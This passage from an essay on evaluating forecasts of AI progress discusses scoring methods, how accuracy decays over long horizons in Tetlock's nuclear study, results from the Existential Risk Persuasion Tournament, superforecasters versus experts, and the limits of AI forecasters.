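It is hard to find out that the panel misses 30% of milestones. If the organiser estimates this only from how often forecasters agree, an error they all share will look like accuracy. Questions that have already resolved are a better guide, as long as the new questions are similar to them. In the 2019 Metaculus tournament, people underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power, so a correction based on the benchmark questions would have made the computing forecasts worse.

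Forecasters can also be scored against several groups with different views. Karger and colleagues describe a project that identified four schools of thought about China and suggested looking for forecasters who could predict what each school would say. An AI version might ask people to predict the forecasts of both company researchers and sceptical economists. This would show who understands both sides and keep a majority from setting the only standard. It wouldn't show which side is right, and both could share an error. AI systems could be another group, but they learn largely from human writing and may have picked up the same mistakes.

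A third method, choice-matching, uses a real outcome. It asks people a long-range question and a related one that will resolve soon, then groups them by their long-range answer. Each person's pay depends partly on their own accuracy on the near-term question and partly on their group's. For example, people who expect AI to do most accounting by 2035 might also expect large firms to hand over simple tax returns to AI by 2028. If so, they can expect to earn the most by giving their true long-range answer, because it groups them with the people whose near-term forecasts they think are most accurate.

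This approach only works if people with different long-range views also make different near-term forecasts, and on AI they often don't. A suitable second question is also hard to find. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their willingness to fund tree planting. Only 54% of participants thought that people willing to pay more for solar panels would also give more for tree planting, and 25% thought they would give less.

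Sometimes an organiser can afford to check a few answers. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule gives people a reason to answer honestly even if each answer has only some chance of being checked. Suppose forecasters predict how ten AI models would perform on an expensive series of workplace trials. The organiser could promise to choose two models at random after the forecasts are in, run the trials on both, and pay forecasters according to their accuracy on those two. If the whole group had overestimated the models, the trials would probably reveal it. This works only for outcomes that someone could pay to measure now, which rules out forecasts about 2040.

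## Whether near-term accuracy supports longer-term forecasts

No one can measure the AI of 2040 today at any price, so people who need a forecast that distant often turn to someone with a good record on nearer questions. Suppose Ann has beaten Ben on questions about the next twelve months, and both have published forecasts for 2040. Her record is a good reason to use her 2040 forecast instead of his only if:

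- at least some forecasts for 2040 are better than a simple baseline,
- people who are ahead at one year tend to stay ahead at fourteen, and
- Ann and Ben disagree about 2040.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If Ann and Ben give the same forecast, it doesn't matter which of them has the better record.

### How quickly accuracy falls

Comparing average scores at different horizons can mislead, because even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has an expected Brier score that depends on the horizon. Suppose a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet. Its chance of arriving is 5% within one year, 51% within 14 years and 92% within 50 years. If q is the chance of arrival, this forecaster's expected Brier score is q(1 − q), or 0.05, 0.25 and 0.07 at the three horizons. Lower scores are better, so the score gets much worse and then much better.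 A fair test therefore compares forecasters with a baseline at each horizon.

The Good Judgment Project asked mostly about events one to six months ahead, but some of its questions stayed open for more than a year. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives unpublished results from the project on how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. The superforecasters' result is encouraging, but the 375-day figure can only include questions that stayed open for over a year, so the questions behind the two figures may differ in difficulty.

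The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, had also studied political experts over longer periods. He wrote in 2015 that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Open Philanthropy re-examined his data and found a smaller decline than this phrase suggests. Most of his ten-year questions and all of his 25-year ones had not reached their end dates when he first published the results.

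They have now. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers compared people who had worked professionally on each topic with other well-educated forecasters. These are the Brier scores:

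| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The baseline gives every country the same probability, the share of cases in which a change really happened. No forecaster could have known that share in advance, so it is a demanding baseline. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about two thirds lower than the baseline's at ten years and half as large at 25. On borders, everyone's error was about a third lower than the baseline's at five and ten years, but only about a tenth lower at 25. (The five-year nuclear scores are uninformative, because only one of the 42 forecast events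 happened that soon.)

One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. It is easy to find one accurate prediction in hindsight, but the specialists as a group also gave higher probabilities to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, with an average of 72%, compared with 52% for the countries that did not.

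The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. The test treats 126 combinations of country, survey and horizon as independent, but all the changes came from three countries, and only 15 of the participants were specialists. Tetlock and colleagues also extend a curve through the errors to 100 years, where the specialists would still beat someone who always answered 50%. That is a low bar, since always answering 0% would have given an error of 0.12 at 25 years, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

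AI also changes much faster than the subjects of the study. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and fewer than a quarter of cases changed over 25 years, whereas the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in under two years. The study may be a better guide to quantities that change more slowly, such as AI's share of electricity use. There is little evidence for AI itself, since Prieto's analysis of the Metaculus tournament found no effect of forecast horizon but could not rule out a large one.

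Long-range forecasters also have to work out how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave lower long-range forecasts than this formula implies. According to the paper's discussion, the nuclear specialists followed the formula more closely, but in the paper's regression, specialists did not differ significantly from other people (p = 0.31).

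### Scoring forecasts from decades ago

Researchers can score long-range forecasts made decades ago instead of waiting 25 years for new ones to resolve. Open Philanthropy looked for studies that had done this and commissioned a new one, but learned little from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that could pass an IQ test but do nothing else would count. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 is much clearer, but the researchers found no figures for exactly that year.

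Even when a forecast is easy to check, the result can be hard to interpret. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration, and hardly anyone recorded a baseline that would show which forecasts were difficult. Most organisers also had no plan to check the answers, which gave participants little reason to try hard.

The commissioned study treated every forecast as a prediction of the year something would first happen. This allowed forecasts to be judged approximately right, but many of the verdicts were strange. People forecasting the AI of 2040 can avoid most of these problems by writing precise questions now and recording probabilities and a baseline, although nobody will benefit until 2040.

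### Do the same people stay ahead?

Forecasting skill seems to last, at least on near-term questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events over two years, and reports that their skill was surprisingly consistent. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, superforecasters also stayed highly accurate two years in a row, though top performers are usually expected to fall back towards the average.

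Top scorers usually fall back towards the average because the best scores in any year come partly from luck. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) ranks 326 people on 94 geopolitical questions and again on 94 later ones, and finds a correlation of 0.36 to 0.40 between the two sets of scores, depending on how it measures accuracy. If people's skill didn't change in between, this correlation is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from lasting skill. With a correlation of 0.4, someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the first set should expect to score only 0.8 above on the second. The superforecasters may have avoided this decline partly because the organisers put them into elite teams, which tend to do better than individuals.

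All of these studies compare near-term questions with other near-term questions. To see how much a short record might be worth at a long horizon, suppose that people's true skills at the two horizons have a correlation of 0.5. The top 2% on the near-term questions score about 2.4 standard deviations above average. Their expected long-range skill is then

2.4 × √0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.8

standard deviations above average, which is better than about three quarters of forecasters. If the correlation were 0.2, they would be only 0.3 above, better than about 62%. Nobody knows the real correlation for AI.

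The nuclear specialists were ahead at both 10 and 25 years, but this is weaker evidence of lasting skill than it seems because the questions were cumulative. A forecaster who expected Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test got credit for it at 10 years and again at 25.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a tournament partly to measure how skill at short-term forecasting relates to skill at long-term forecasting. From June to October 2022, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, some to be resolved in 2024 and others as late as 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts reverse the numbers. Participants forecast alone and in teams, debated in writing, and could win money for accuracy and for explanations that improved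 other people's forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the organisers hoped that sharing the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree. Few people changed their minds. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gives a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gives 9% and 1%. Since discussion hadn't settled the disagreement, the obvious next step was to compare the two groups' accuracy on the questions that resolved first.

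By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
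| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, though, the groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The four AI questions were only about a tenth of the total, so even a clear lead on them hardly affects the overall score.

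Both groups forecast far more accurately than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of "no change" or a simple extension of the trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile, but there was only weak evidence that the medians beat "no change" and no evidence that they beat extending the trend.

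### Why accuracy didn't favour either side

The institute then compared each forecaster's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk, up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result compares people's near-term accuracy with their opinions about 2100, and nobody knows yet whose opinions are right, so it doesn't show that near-term skill is useless at long range. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. If the most accurate people had all given low estimates of risk, they might have had better judgment in general, or just a habit of expecting little change, which worked well up to 2024 and may not work later.

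Noise in the scores would also hide part of any real relationship. Suppose each person's score, X, is the sum of their true skill, T, and independent luck. Luck has no connection with their opinion, Y, but it makes the scores more spread out, so

correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √reliability,

where the reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. This is called attenuation. With a true correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.32.

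Attenuation alone probably can't explain a result near zero if the true relationship is strong. With 169 people, chance would usually produce a correlation of no more than about 0.15 in either direction. If the scores have a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.32, which would have been easy to notice, but a true correlation of 0.2 would shrink to 0.13 and could easily go unnoticed. The 0.4 figure is a rough guide at best, because the people in the 2021 study chose their own questions and answered only about 14 each on average. If the reliability were only 0.1, even a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.16.

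The opinions are noisy too, which weakens the correlation further. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, their estimates were about a million times lower if they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. The effect is probably smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such risks, but nobody had tested them.

A simpler explanation is that, as Rosenberg and colleagues noted, people who disagreed about the distant future often agreed about the near future. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the participants most and least concerned about AI had given surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators, so their scores on such questions could not differ much.

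Tetlock and colleagues also asked the 1997 group about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists gave 11% by 2022, and the others gave 18%. The two groups' average forecasts were 29% and 30% for use by 2047, and 40% and 42% for use by 2097. The specialists had the better record, but the groups nearly agreed about the distant future, so that record is no reason to raise or lower the long-term forecast.

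One measure in the tournament did favour the side that saw less risk. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is testing whether this ability is an early sign of long-range accuracy, but it may only show that these people understood what the other forecasters thought.

The next questions resolve in 2030, when the institute can check whether people who were accurate about 2024 were also accurate about 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times as much as the experts did (0.99/0.91), which is hardly any evidence in their favour.

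### Superforecasters or specialists?

The experts gave the four AI results probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. The same wave of progress produced all four results, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than a single result with a ratio of about 3. Multiplying the four ratios would make the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

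The experts may also have been closer because they knew more about AI, or because people tend to expect a lot from their own field. The climate questions suggest that enthusiasm was at least part of it:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide that machines removed from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

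The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on AI, where progress was fast, but further off on climate technology, where it was slow. Someone who checked only the AI forecasts could easily conclude that the experts did better because they knew more, when they may just have been more optimistic.

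Specialists in the nuclear study didn't show the same bias. When they gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they studied, since alarm makes their work seem more important. The researchers think specialists may have done well on nuclear weapons because the engineering requirements are well understood, whereas the causes of border changes are not.

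If that explanation is right, which group to rely on should depend on the question. Specialists should be better at forecasting how model performance will respond to more computing power, because they know the technical constraints. Their advantage is less obvious when forecasting whether voters will turn against data centres. Nobody has directly tested whether the groups' relative accuracy depends on the type of question in this way.

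Superforecasters have by far the better general record. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But the organisers chose questions about near-future events that they judged to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. The authors acknowledge that no one has tested whether the same methods produce good forecasts of very rare events.

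A good record can come from ignoring rare events. In Sempere's example, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. Someone who says 0% every year will have a slightly better Brier score than someone who correctly says 2%, as long as the catastrophe doesn't happen. The chance of 20 years in a row without a catastrophe is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so after 20 years the forecaster who says 0% will usually have the better score. Sempere worries that superforecasters have learned to expect little change in the same way, because that rule works well over a few months, and they may not know where the habit came from.

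Forecasters usually do best by finding out how often similar things have happened and then adjusting a little. Relying on this method would explain why top forecasters keep underestimating AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. People who reasoned from a big idea, such as that more computing power reliably makes models better, have recently forecast AI more accurately, although this approach does worse in most other fields.

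Some forecasting researchers reply that the misses since 2022 may need no special explanation. Even calibrated forecasters are sometimes surprised, and because AI results are so correlated, the misses could amount to one piece of bad luck. This defence was reasonable after the first misses but is less convincing now, because superforecasters made new forecasts in 2025, knowing about the earlier surprises, and were too low again. If each round had an independent one-in-ten chance of such a surprise, two in a row would happen one time in a hundred, though the rounds are probably not fully independent.

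Superforecasters don't all agree about AI, and neither do experts. Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, which also has an excellent record, expects more from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. The tournament's experts were unusual too. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes risks from AI very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a reader of the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been even less typical.

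For AI benchmarks over the next year or two, the evidence favours specialists, or at least people who start from the current trend. For political and social effects, the case for preferring either group is weak, and it makes sense to combine their forecasts, since the tournament's medians beat most of the individual forecasters. But combining forecasts won't fix an error both groups share. Averaging the two groups' probabilities for the four AI results still gives only about 17%.

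### AI forecasters and harder questions

AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but most of the questions they have answered are short-range and unconditional. Astral Codex Ten discusses how well this success might carry over to other kinds of questions.

The AI systems that did badly on the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional questions didn't seem to fully understand what a condition was. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. They are preparing a new test.

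Questions about what a decision would cause are even harder, because the circumstances that lead to a decision can also affect the outcome. For example, a severe epidemic can lead to both mask orders and more deaths. An AI forecaster could try to separate the decision's effect from that of the circumstances by estimating the result under every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for a machine.

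Nobody can rerun history to check the answer to a causal question, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, which shows the range of outcomes and the effect of the change. The real world is much harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment may still show how much less accurate an AI system is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

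AI systems also seem to have trouble forecasting AI, as people do. Researchers at the institute said that telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't solve this, because the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.

Long-range accuracy is the hardest to test. The study of 25-year forecasts tested people, and for AI systems even one more month can matter. FutureSearch found that two setups that were equally accurate 30 days ahead differed in accuracy at 60 days. Ideally, researchers would train an AI system only on old texts and ask it to forecast modern events. They would have to keep every later fact out of the training data, and the system would have much less to learn from, so it might forecast badly for reasons that don't apply to current systems.

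Researchers could instead record an AI system's forecasts for 2031 now and wait to score them. But developers replace their models every few months, so the model that made the forecasts will be long out of date by then. In contrast, researchers can still ask a human forecaster with a good five-year record about the next five years.
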